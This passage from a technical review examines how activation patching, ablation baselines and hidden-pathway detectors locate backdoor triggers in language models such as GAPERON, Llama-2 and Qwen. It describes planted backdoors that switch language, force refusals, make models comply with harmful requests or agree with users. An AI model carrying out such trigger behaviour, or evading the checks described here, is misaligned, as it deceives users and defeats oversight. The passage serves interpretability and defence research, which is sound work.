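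Because of concerns like these, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that write equations, avoids noise and uses averages and related tokens instead. Zhang and Nanda allow noise when a string has no analogue or when the tokens can't be aligned. A secret phrase can present both problems, so a direct test on one is more informative here than many tests on sentences about John and Mary.

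### Noise against common words in GAPERON

Kulumba and colleagues ran that test because in 6 of 10 cases, after they noised the French trigger, the 8B model wrote degenerate text such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. The counterfactual was supposed to be a model that continues in English.

The researchers repeated their central measurements with common English words, drawn at random from a pool of 50. They compared both methods on the same 30 prompts, with five random draws per prompt. Every prompt ended with the trigger, so the trigger's ninth token was also the final position. For most measurements, they restored the residual stream at that position at one layer and recorded the recovery.

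| Measurement | Noise | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference, counterfactual run | −0.9, widely spread | −2.4, tightly grouped |
| Recovery from the residual stream, layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery from the residual stream, layers 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of common words | Within about 3 points of noise |
| Recovery from the MLP in layer 31 | Within about 3 points of common words | Within about 3 points of noise |
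| Share of the French signal removed by noising the final position | Over 100% | About 95% |

At least one noised run had a logit difference above zero, so the noise did not always make the model favor English. Common words consistently made it favor English.

The agreement at layer 31 is not very informative. It is the last layer, so restoring the final position's residual stream there brings back the triggered output almost by definition, whatever the other positions contain. The agreement at layers 7 and 15 is more informative, because the layers after them can still attend to the altered trigger positions. By layer 7, the final position evidently carries enough of the trigger's signal that the content of those positions matters little.

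### Which way the baseline moves a percentage

Kulumba and colleagues mistakenly argue that garbage in the counterfactual run makes the gap between the runs artificially wide, and that this inflates every recovery percentage. By their own medians, the gap is narrower under noise (5.5 + 0.9 = 6.4) than under common words (7.9). A wider gap would also lower the recovery percentage for a given gain, because the gap is the denominator of the recovery formula. Their appendix is more accurate, noting that the wider gap under common words slightly lowers recovery compared with noise.

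Even the corrected version is true only if the patch adds the same amount to the logit difference in both cases. It could instead bring the output to the same final value:

| What stays the same | Recovery against noise | Recovery against common words |
|---|---|---|
| The patch adds 2 to the logit difference | 2 / 6.4 = 31% | 2 / 7.9 = 25% |
| The patch brings the logit difference to 3 | 3.9 / 6.4 = 61% | 5.4 / 7.9 = 68% |

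Noise makes a component look more important if patching it produces a fixed gain, but less important if patching it produces a fixed final value. A component whose new output adds to the output of the rest of the network is closer to the first case, and a patch late in the network that overrides the rest is closer to the second. Noise can therefore inflate or reduce recovery, and readers can't tell which if a researcher reports only percentages.

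Equal percentages can correspond to unequal effects for the same reason. Patching the last MLP recovers about 62% of the gap with either noise or common words as the counterfactual, but the gain is 4.0 with noise and 4.9 with common words. The patch replaces the MLP's contribution in the counterfactual run with its contribution after the trigger. The MLP was probably contributing more towards English with common words, so the patch removed more.

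Noising percentages can even reverse the order of the two counterfactuals. In one experiment, Kulumba and colleagues put noise-run activations into the triggered run late in the network and removed about 108% of the French signal. They read figures above 100% as a sign that the noised activations actively push the model away from French. With a median gap of 6.4, removing 108% lowers the logit difference from 5.5 to about −1.4. Removing 95% of the common-word gap lowers it to about −2.0, which is further from French. Noise scores higher mainly because its baseline is so close to zero.

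These figures treat medians as if they came from a single prompt, which is good enough to show the direction of an effect. The problem can be worse for individual prompts. If noise barely changes the output, the gap is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a trivial fluctuation into an enormous percentage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* caps extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes the curves presentable but doesn't fix the measurement for prompts where the noise failed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* reports the raw gain in logit difference instead. Kulumba and colleagues also switched to raw values for their shuffled-trigger controls, because shuffled and noised triggers gave nearly the same output.

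Small denominators can also occur without noise. In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda also tried a metric from earlier work that divides by the probability of the correct answer in the counterfactual run. Replacing the numbers made that probability tiny, which caused a very large peak in the metric. Noise left the probability higher, so it inflated the metric much less.

### The gap at layer 3

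Layer 3 recovers 1% under noise and 47% under common words, and differences in the baseline cannot explain the gap. On the medians, the same restored vector leaves the model at about −0.8 under noise, leaning towards English, and at about +1.3 under common words, leaning towards French. Measured against the common-word baseline, −0.8 would still be a recovery of only 20%.

Kulumba and colleagues also conclude that the difference is too large for the denominator to explain, although elsewhere in the paper they write that noise inflates early-layer recovery, the opposite of what happened here. They believe that the attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which combine the trigger's tokens, receive meaningless input from the noised positions and cannot finish combining them, while common words still give the heads coherent input.

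The first half of that is plausible, but the second needs correcting. Common words at the first eight positions contain no more of the trigger than noise does, so the later heads have nothing to combine in either case. If restoring the final position at layer 3 recovers 47%, the information needed for that recovery must already have been there. The simpler reading is that close to half of the trigger's effect is available at the final position by layer 3, and that noise at the other positions masks it before it reaches the output.

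Two other results fit this reading. In the layer-by-layer experiment by Lasnier and colleagues, which involved no noise, the 8B model's signal settled at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. They used a different metric, but a figure of 1% at layer 3 would be hard to reconcile with their result. Kulumba and colleagues also blocked attention to the trigger's tokens by zeroing what later positions could read from them. When the blocking began at layer 0, the output stayed firmly English no matter how many further layers they blocked. Zeroing can do damage of its own, so this is only supporting evidence, but it also suggests that processing of the trigger starts early.

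All this is hard to reconcile with their statement that every structural finding is the same under both methods. One of those findings is that recovery follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at layers 4 and 5. They plotted the full curve using noise. With common words, they measured only layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31, too few to locate the steepest part. Recovery with common words had already reached 47% at layer 3, so it may well have risen fastest before that. The claim that the model assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7 also rests on the noise-based curve.

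Using noise also weakens the search for individual heads. Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time with noise and found that none recovered more than about 3%. They conclude that the effect is distributed across many heads. But if noise can suppress nearly all the effect of the entire residual stream at layer 3, it can also suppress the effect of one head there. They also left out the heads in layers 0 to 2, where some of the most important ones would be if the common-word result is right. The effect may still be distributed across many heads, but a search with noise was poorly suited to finding a dominant one.

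Their other findings are better supported. Noising the final position at layers 5, 15 and 31 removes nearly all of the French signal with either counterfactual. The last MLP also has a large effect with either counterfactual, although they did not re-run the other MLPs with common words to confirm that its effect is still the largest. The difference between the intact and shuffled triggers appears in the unpatched outputs, so it doesn't depend on noise.

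Kulumba and colleagues recommend that future patching studies check their counterfactual against an alternative. In this model, their noise and common-word counterfactuals gave similar results once the trigger's signal had reached the final position, but very different results while the signal was still forming. This suggests that anyone looking for the components that recognize a trigger needs the second counterfactual at every early layer and for the individual heads in those layers.

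## Averages, zeros and a second model as baselines

Noise and replacement strings both change the input. A researcher can instead leave the input alone and overwrite one component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or the component's average over many texts. This is a form of ablation, and it doesn't require a string to replace the trigger. But the average depends on which texts are used, and a rare trigger can be almost absent from one set of texts and present throughout another.

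### Fixed values for one activation

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x. Suppose A(x) is 10 when x contains the trigger and 2 otherwise, in a dataset where 0.02% of inputs contain the trigger. That share is realistic, since it is roughly what Antoun and colleagues give for the GAPERON text on which they trained their sparse autoencoders.

| Baseline | Replacement for A(x) | Value in the example |
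|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ), over all n inputs | 2.0016 |
| Untriggered mean | (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ), over n inputs without the trigger | 2 |
| Triggered mean | (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ), over n inputs with the trigger | 10 |
| Optimal constant | The value a that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, a) | 2 if the inputs lack the trigger, 10 if they contain it |

In the last row, L(x, a) measures how far the model's prediction on x moves from its normal prediction when the component outputs a.

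Zero is usually not a neutral baseline. The imaginary component outputs 2 on ordinary text, and later components may rely on that 2, so setting the output to zero removes more than the trigger's signal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences about John and Mary, gives this as a reason to avoid zeros and reports that they produced noisy results.

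Zero makes more sense as a baseline for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most inputs. But an autoencoder's imperfect copy of an activation can itself stop the language switch, so Antoun and colleagues counted a result only if the model still switched at least half the time with the copy in place and no features removed. Under that rule, zeroing the selected features in layer 15 of the 8B model lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points.

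Li and Janson proposed the optimal constant to separate the loss of information from the harm done by a misleading replacement. No other replacement that ignores the input disturbs the model's predictions less on average. This includes random replacements, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average disturbance is at least that of the best constant in the mixture. The mean would be the best constant if the rest of the network were linear and the loss were a squared distance, but neither is true for a language model.

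On the sentences about John and Mary, setting the median component to the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as setting it to the mean, and 11% as much as setting it to zero. The optimal constant also ranked components most similarly to swapping the names, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

Fitting the optimal constant on triggered inputs can make a backdoor component look irrelevant. The best value for the hypothetical component is then 10, which is exactly the signal the trigger produces, so the ablation changes nothing. Fitting on untriggered inputs avoids this, although the constant is then no longer optimal for the triggered runs that receive it.

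Mueller and colleagues fit their version to the task's labels instead of the model's own predictions, so the result on triggered inputs would depend on whether the label was the triggered answer or the ordinary one.

Li and Janson admit that a fitted constant could also activate a mechanism the model wasn't using. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste a model's capacity, but a backdoored model has at least one dormant mechanism by design.

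Sometimes the choice of baseline makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads restored ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean over ordinary sums or a value specific to each example.

The baseline matters more when the effects are subtle. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, to find backup heads that take over when others fail. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with activations from randomly chosen prompts and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trigger that works through several redundant heads would present the same difficulty.

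### What averaging does to a rare behavior

If a share p of the inputs contains the trigger, then

dataset mean = (1 − p) × untriggered mean + p × triggered mean

With p at 0.02%, the triggered runs move the mean by one five-thousandth of the distance between the two averages. A random sample of 1,000 texts has about an 82% chance of containing no triggered run. In practice, the mean over ordinary text is therefore an untriggered mean. Patching it into a triggered run is a reasonable way to test whether the behavior stops, but the mean is no use for restoring the behavior because it contains almost nothing of the trigger.

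A mean over an evaluation set can be very different. If half the prompts contain the trigger, the hypothetical component's mean is 6. Patching 6 into a triggered run removes only half the signal, and the rest may still set off the behavior. Readers therefore learn little from the term "mean ablation" in a backdoor experiment unless the researcher also reports the share of triggered inputs.

*Interpretability in the Wild* dealt with a similar problem by averaging over sentences that use three different names once each. An average over the task's own sentences would have kept whatever they all had in common, including information that helps with the task.

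A mean over triggered inputs, like the one Lasnier and colleagues patched in, suits a backdoor that switches the model to French, because much of the signal should be the same whatever the passage. It works less well when the triggered behavior depends more on the context, because averaging blurs whatever varies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with any answer the user suggests when a certain phrase is present, so it names Quito as the capital of Peru if the user does. Averaging over many such prompts could preserve a general signal to agree with the user. But for a head that copies the suggested answer, the mean would blend Quito with all the other suggestions, and patching it in would probably make the head look unimportant.

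As in their experiment, putting a triggered mean into an untriggered run also erases what the component was carrying about the current input. The two effects can be written separately:

triggered mean − A(x) = (triggered mean − untriggered mean) + (untriggered mean − A(x))

The first bracket is the average effect of the trigger, and the second is the erasure that patching in the untriggered mean would cause by itself. Subtracting the effect of the erasure removes it only approximately, because the two changes can interact later in the network.

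### Early MLPs and an average without the trigger

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made an early attempt to use averages to locate a language model's backdoor. They studied small three-layer models trained on lists of positive and negative words, and the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The trigger made the small models produce negative words and GPT-2 Medium produce toxic text. They averaged each module's output over benign and toxic texts without the trigger, then inserted the average into triggered runs.

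In the small models, replacing any of the three MLPs eliminated the negative words. Replacing the first attention layer also eliminated them but made the output incoherent. Replacing the other attention layers had less consistent effects, and replacing the second one made the output more negative.

The results for GPT-2 Medium were weaker. The backdoor was weak, with an average toxicity score of 0.29 on triggered inputs. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing it in layer 5 had no effect. Replacing the first MLP lowered the score to zero, but removing first-layer modules again made the text incoherent, and incoherent text may score as non-toxic even if the backdoor still works. Modules from layer 9 onward had no significant effect.

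Lamparth and Reuel conclude that early MLPs matter most. Leaving the trigger out of the average was the right choice, and including toxic text probably made the test conservative, since the replacement could still make toxic output slightly more likely. However, the average for GPT-2 Medium came only from the ninth token position, which may not have been typical of other positions, including those of the trigger's tokens. Their conclusion is reasonable for this backdoor, but it may not apply to GAPERON's triggers, which are far more reliable and date from pretraining.

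They also tried ordinary patching in the small models, replacing a module's output in a triggered run with its output on two positive words. Almost all the negativity disappeared, and they took this to mean that the patch had disrupted the model too much. That may be so, but the negativity would also disappear if the modules were necessary for it.

### Backdoor Attribution and the 3% figure

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two baselines in sequence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of backdoor. These made the models label sports stories as world news, refuse every request with a fixed sentence, or comply with harmful requests.

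To rank the attention heads, one study averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered inputs. It put that average into untriggered runs, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. It then set the highest-ranked heads to zero in triggered runs and measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior.

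According to their abstract, ablating about 3% of heads is enough to cut the success rate by over 90%. They repeat the claim in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. Their own results support it in two of the six cases:

| Model | Backdoor | Success before | Success with 32 heads at zero | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100% | 9.68% | 90% |
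| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.53% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.78% | 3.52% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.94% | 30.65% | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.62% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.91% | 54.30% | 31% |

For the fixed refusal in Qwen-2.5, zeroing 32 heads even worked less well than zeroing 16, which had lowered the success rate to 82.42%.

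Yu and colleagues also did not zero 32 random heads for comparison, so some of each fall could be general damage. How much this matters depends on the scoring. The fixed refusal counts as a successful attack only if the exact sentence appears, so a reworded refusal would be scored as a failed attack. Harmful compliance counts as a success whenever the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so even gibberish would count. The fall in harmful compliance to 3.52% in Llama-2 is therefore the most convincing of the six, because the model must have gone back to refusing.

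The two steps also test different things, first sufficiency and then necessity. Kulumba and colleagues got different results from these two tests in the 8B GAPERON model. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the French signal, but zeroing it did not weaken the trigger enough to explain what the layer does. Zeroing also removes each head's ordinary output along with any trigger signal, so mean outputs from untriggered inputs would have been a cleaner choice for Yu and colleagues' second step.

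Their evidence for the triggered averages is better. They added up the averages of the top 32 heads and inserted the sum into untriggered runs. At the best layer, this raised the success rate from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Sums from randomly chosen heads reached at most 7%. The selected averages contain something that can set off each backdoor, although removing the heads often fails to stop the backdoor.

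*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found much larger effects from single heads using another baseline, which makes a head spread its attention evenly over the text. Doing this to one head in a critical layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut the success rate by 38% to 60%. Yu and colleagues saw no change when they zeroed the top-ranked head in a Qwen model with a nearly identical trigger phrase. The baseline may not fully explain the difference, since the two teams trained their models separately. But a head with uniform attention still writes to the residual stream, and it writes a mixture it would rarely produce otherwise. Some of the larger effect could come from that mixture rather than from the loss of the head's normal function.

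### An unpoisoned model as the baseline

A researcher can keep the trigger string unchanged by using a second model as the baseline. They give the same triggered input to a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one, then compare the activations. The string's language, tokens and length are identical in both runs, which is impossible with a replacement string.

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared poisoned and unpoisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that their attention patterns differed in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes trigger processing with other changes that poisoning made to the model. They prefer to compare real triggers with fake ones within one poisoned model.

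Lamparth and Reuel's results give some support to the objection. In a separate experiment, they froze a single MLP in GPT-2 Medium while training the backdoor. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14. Yet replacing modules in the later of these layers after training had made no significant difference. The places where training changes a model can evidently be a poor guide to where the model processes the trigger.

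The objection is strongest when the comparison uses only triggered inputs. Running both models with and without the trigger allows a subtraction:

effect of poisoning on the trigger response = (poisoned, trigger − poisoned, no trigger) − (unpoisoned, trigger − unpoisoned, no trigger)

Changes that affect all inputs equally cancel out, and so does the response any model would have to such an odd string. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for BERT, an older language model, on a sentiment task. Attention concentrated heavily on the trigger's tokens only when the model was poisoned and the input contained the trigger. This is good evidence that poisoning created the pattern, but showing that the pattern causes the wrong answer would require intervening on the attention heads involved.

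The subtraction can't remove every side effect of poisoning. Poisoning might make a model more sensitive to all strange phrases, which would look like a response to the trigger. Running fake triggers through both models would reveal this broader sensitivity. The unpoisoned model should have had the same training apart from the poisoned examples, or the difference will include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

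Comparing individual heads requires both models to start from the same weights, because a given head may have different functions in two independently trained models. This is easy to do when the backdoor is added by fine-tuning. When it is added during pretraining, as in GAPERON, researchers would have to pretrain a second model, and the two could diverge greatly over trillions of tokens even if they started from the same weights.

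## What off-distribution means when the trigger itself is rare

Researchers often criticize patching experiments for being off-distribution, which can mean three things. The counterfactual text may be unlike anything the model normally receives, the patched activation may be unlike anything that part of the model normally produces, or the patch may make later layers compute something they never compute otherwise. The third makes a patch misleading about how the model works, and unusual text or activations don't reliably show whether it has happened.

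Text containing "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is very unusual, but when a GAPERON model processes it without any intervention, the output is still the model's own behavior on that input. A rule against all unusual text would exclude the triggered behavior under study.

### When the activation and the computation disagree

An activation can be abnormal without changing the rest of the computation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and a patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the rest of the model receives the same input however large v is.

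The opposite can also happen. In another of their examples, a layer's output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄) / 2

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, which is the second input's answer. The copied value, 3, is perfectly normal for h₂. But h₂ has no net effect in either natural run, where h₃ and h₄ decide the answer.

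Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but approximate cancellation seems quite possible with triggers. If two attention heads respond to the trigger in opposite ways, patching them one at a time would make one look helpful and the other harmful, even if their combined effect is almost zero. Patching both at once would reveal this.

Whether an activation counts as unusual also depends on how much of the model one looks at. Suppose a head's entire output is copied from a triggered run into a counterfactual run. The head does produce that output without patching, but the residual stream now adds it to everything else from the counterfactual run, and that sum may never occur without patching.

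Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates can move activations outside any convex natural region except a box aligned with those coordinates. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, patching one coordinate can combine (r, 0) and (0, r) into (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the center. Better counterfactual strings can therefore make patched states less strange, but they can't generally keep every partial patch inside the natural region.

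### No fresh draws of a unique string

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens because this keeps the model in distribution. They mean this in a strict sense, in which the replacement prompts are distributed like fresh draws of the original prompts. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives another valid sentence of the same kind, which could just as well have been the original.

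A counterfactual for a backdoor cannot meet this standard, because it lacks the trigger and every triggered input contains it. The researcher has to choose a distribution wider than the triggered inputs instead.

Replacing the trigger with ordinary text makes the counterfactual run as natural as possible, because the model was trained on a great deal of such text. But the patching results will then include the model's response to unusual strings in general, as well as its response to the trigger itself.

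The alternative is a family of equally odd strings, any of which could have been the trigger. This works well when the family is known, as in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where each trigger consists of three random words. Anyone with the word list can draw more phrases the same way, and before training nothing distinguishes the real trigger from them. For GAPERON, the family is a guess. Lasnier and colleagues chose Latin phrases with matching token counts, but someone else might have chosen any capitalized foreign phrase, which would share fewer features with the trigger and so cancel out fewer of them.

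Even a perfectly matched fake trigger is less familiar to the model than the real one, so it is a more unusual input. Researchers who plant their own backdoor could avoid this by also planting decoys, phrases from the same family that appear as often as the trigger in training but always precede ordinary English. A decoy would be as odd and as familiar as the trigger but wouldn't have its effect. This doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

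### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs of the intended class produce. Divergence is harmless if it does not affect the computation in question, as when Wv = 0. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context but affects the output after the patch.

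They stress that the harm from an off-distribution patch depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a patch makes GAPERON write French by a route that the trigger never uses, the result is still evidence that the patched component can switch the language, but not evidence of how the trigger does so.

Their main example is a small network with three hidden units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
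- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero. The patch adds the average difference between the A vectors and the B vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B vector.

| Vector | Value | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
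| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the A vectors | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch changes both answers to "A", so it looks completely successful. In one case it works through unit 1, as a natural A vector can, but in the other it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

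Grant and colleagues try to expose the hidden pathway by moving the patched vector to the nearest point between the natural A vectors. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the answer "A" disappears, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But the same correction also removes the answer in the case that used unit 1. Both patched vectors land on the average of the A vectors, which the network does not classify as A. Losing the effect after such a correction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway. Similarly, a triggered mean may not set off a backdoor even if each activation in the average does.

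A patch can also have effects that the test prompts don't reveal. In an extended version of the network, a context signal too weak to change the answer in any unpatched run makes a patched run output a third class. Grant and colleagues advise testing patches in varied contexts but admit that nobody can test them all.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching an activation along a single direction can change the output by combining two directions that each do nothing in ordinary use. One is a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies between natural inputs.

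Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant, so h₃ carries the signal. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, matching the x = 5 run, even though h₃ hasn't changed.

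Makelov and colleagues then found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. Patching along a direction inside one MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the direction's disconnected part. Patching the entire MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%. In the residual stream, patching along a direction lowered it by 140.7%, and patching the full stream lowered it by 123.6%.

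Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how the network represents information. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, and that a genuine representation need not avoid those the next layer ignores. They also applied the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the toy network's genuine direction. They calculated that the patch then moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would give the wrong result for h₃.

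That calculation is flawed because it leaves the remaining piece of the direction shorter than unit length, which shrinks the patch. Wu and colleagues add that restoring the length would make the result worse, but it brings the output back to 5. The test still doesn't distinguish the two candidates, because the misleading direction also gives 5. The toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the candidates become identical once their disconnected parts are removed, and the network can't show whether the test works.

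The evidence from real models is more useful. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with this much influence would reliably change the answer. That is reasonable, but their result with random weights is harder to dismiss. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in the layer, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the patch's success in this case can't be evidence that the layer stores the relevant information.

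Someone who trains a direction to switch a backdoor on should therefore also patch the whole component. If patching along the direction switches the backdoor on but patching the whole component has no effect, the direction is poor evidence that the component takes part in the trigger's mechanism.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt, but a patch can raise u·x above b and activate them.

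The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. These included whole-activation patches, average differences and directions trained with DAS. They counted a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it failed once they switched off the planted pathways.

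Their detector reruns a patched model while holding later MLP neurons within the range they normally occupy. It takes that range from natural runs with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. The score is

max(0, s × (LD − LD clamped)) / median natural |LD|

where LD is the logit difference after the patch and s is its sign. A score of 1 means that the decision loses as much support as a typical natural decision has in total.

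The table gives each score's AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Each range covers the averages for all combinations of model and task.

| Score | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor or local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
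| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances measure how unusual the patched activation is at its own site. Nearest-neighbor distance compares it with the closest natural activation, local-PCA distance compares it with a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbors, and Mahalanobis distance compares it with the overall spread of natural activations. On the pronoun task, the first two did worse than chance at separating misleading patches from genuine ones in every model, because the misleading patches tended to look more natural. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, whereas genuine success often needs a bigger change. Reversing the scores wouldn't give a dependable detector, since they were close to chance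 on the agreement task in the Pythia models.

This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a patching tool for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The tool measures a patch's Mahalanobis distance from natural activations and classifies the patch as pernicious if both the distance and the patch's effect are large. Based on Liu and Chen's results, it would miss many misleading patches that look normal.

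Clamping works well when individual neurons leave their normal range, which is what it measures. In the harder test, 128 neurons each stayed within their normal range and only their combination was new. Clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on pronouns. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but the score on pronouns in Qwen was only 0.48.

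Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in the unmodified models. For standard interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1, and for whole-activation patches the figure was 0.0% in all four models. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but these patches came from closely matched pairs of prompts. A trigger has much less in common with nine common words, and even less with noise.

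Qwen2.5-7B was the exception when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had previously found and the main directions of natural variation. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1. Under the same restriction, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B did. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off.

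The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In the planted models, the detector with the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it.

### Where a backdoor differs from a planted pathway

Like these pathways, a backdoor does nothing on ordinary prompts, so a benchmark of ordinary prompts won't reveal it. But a real input does activate the backdoor, and training, rather than a patch, connected that input to the behavior. A denoising patch that makes GAPERON write French through the backdoor has therefore produced the right answer by the right mechanism.

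A detector that learns what is natural from ordinary text would wrongly treat the neurons' response to the trigger as unnatural. The trigger is so rare in GAPERON's training text that a range without the top 0.1% of values would probably exclude that response. Clamping to this range would then suppress the backdoor, and the detector would report it as a hidden pathway. Nadaf's tool could make the same mistake because it learns the normal spread from clean data.

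The remedy is to take the normal ranges from triggered runs on many different passages, so that the detector tests whether a patch relies on activity that the trigger itself never produces. Using ranges from ordinary French text would instead test whether the patch makes the model write French in the usual way. With either set of ranges, Liu and Chen's detector would miss a false route through attention or earlier tokens, because it covers only MLP neurons at the final position.

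Backdoors also pose a risk to research on other behaviors in the same model. When Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task went mostly through those pathways. Someone who trains a direction to make GAPERON write French, hoping to study translation, might likewise end up using the backdoor and be unable to tell from the success rate.

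Liu and Chen reduced the problem in GPT-2 by penalizing unusual activity in later layers during training. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied on such pathways from nearly all to under 5%. If the reference is ordinary text, the penalty might also steer a search away from a backdoor, which would help when studying translation but defeat the purpose when studying the trigger.

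### Glitch tokens

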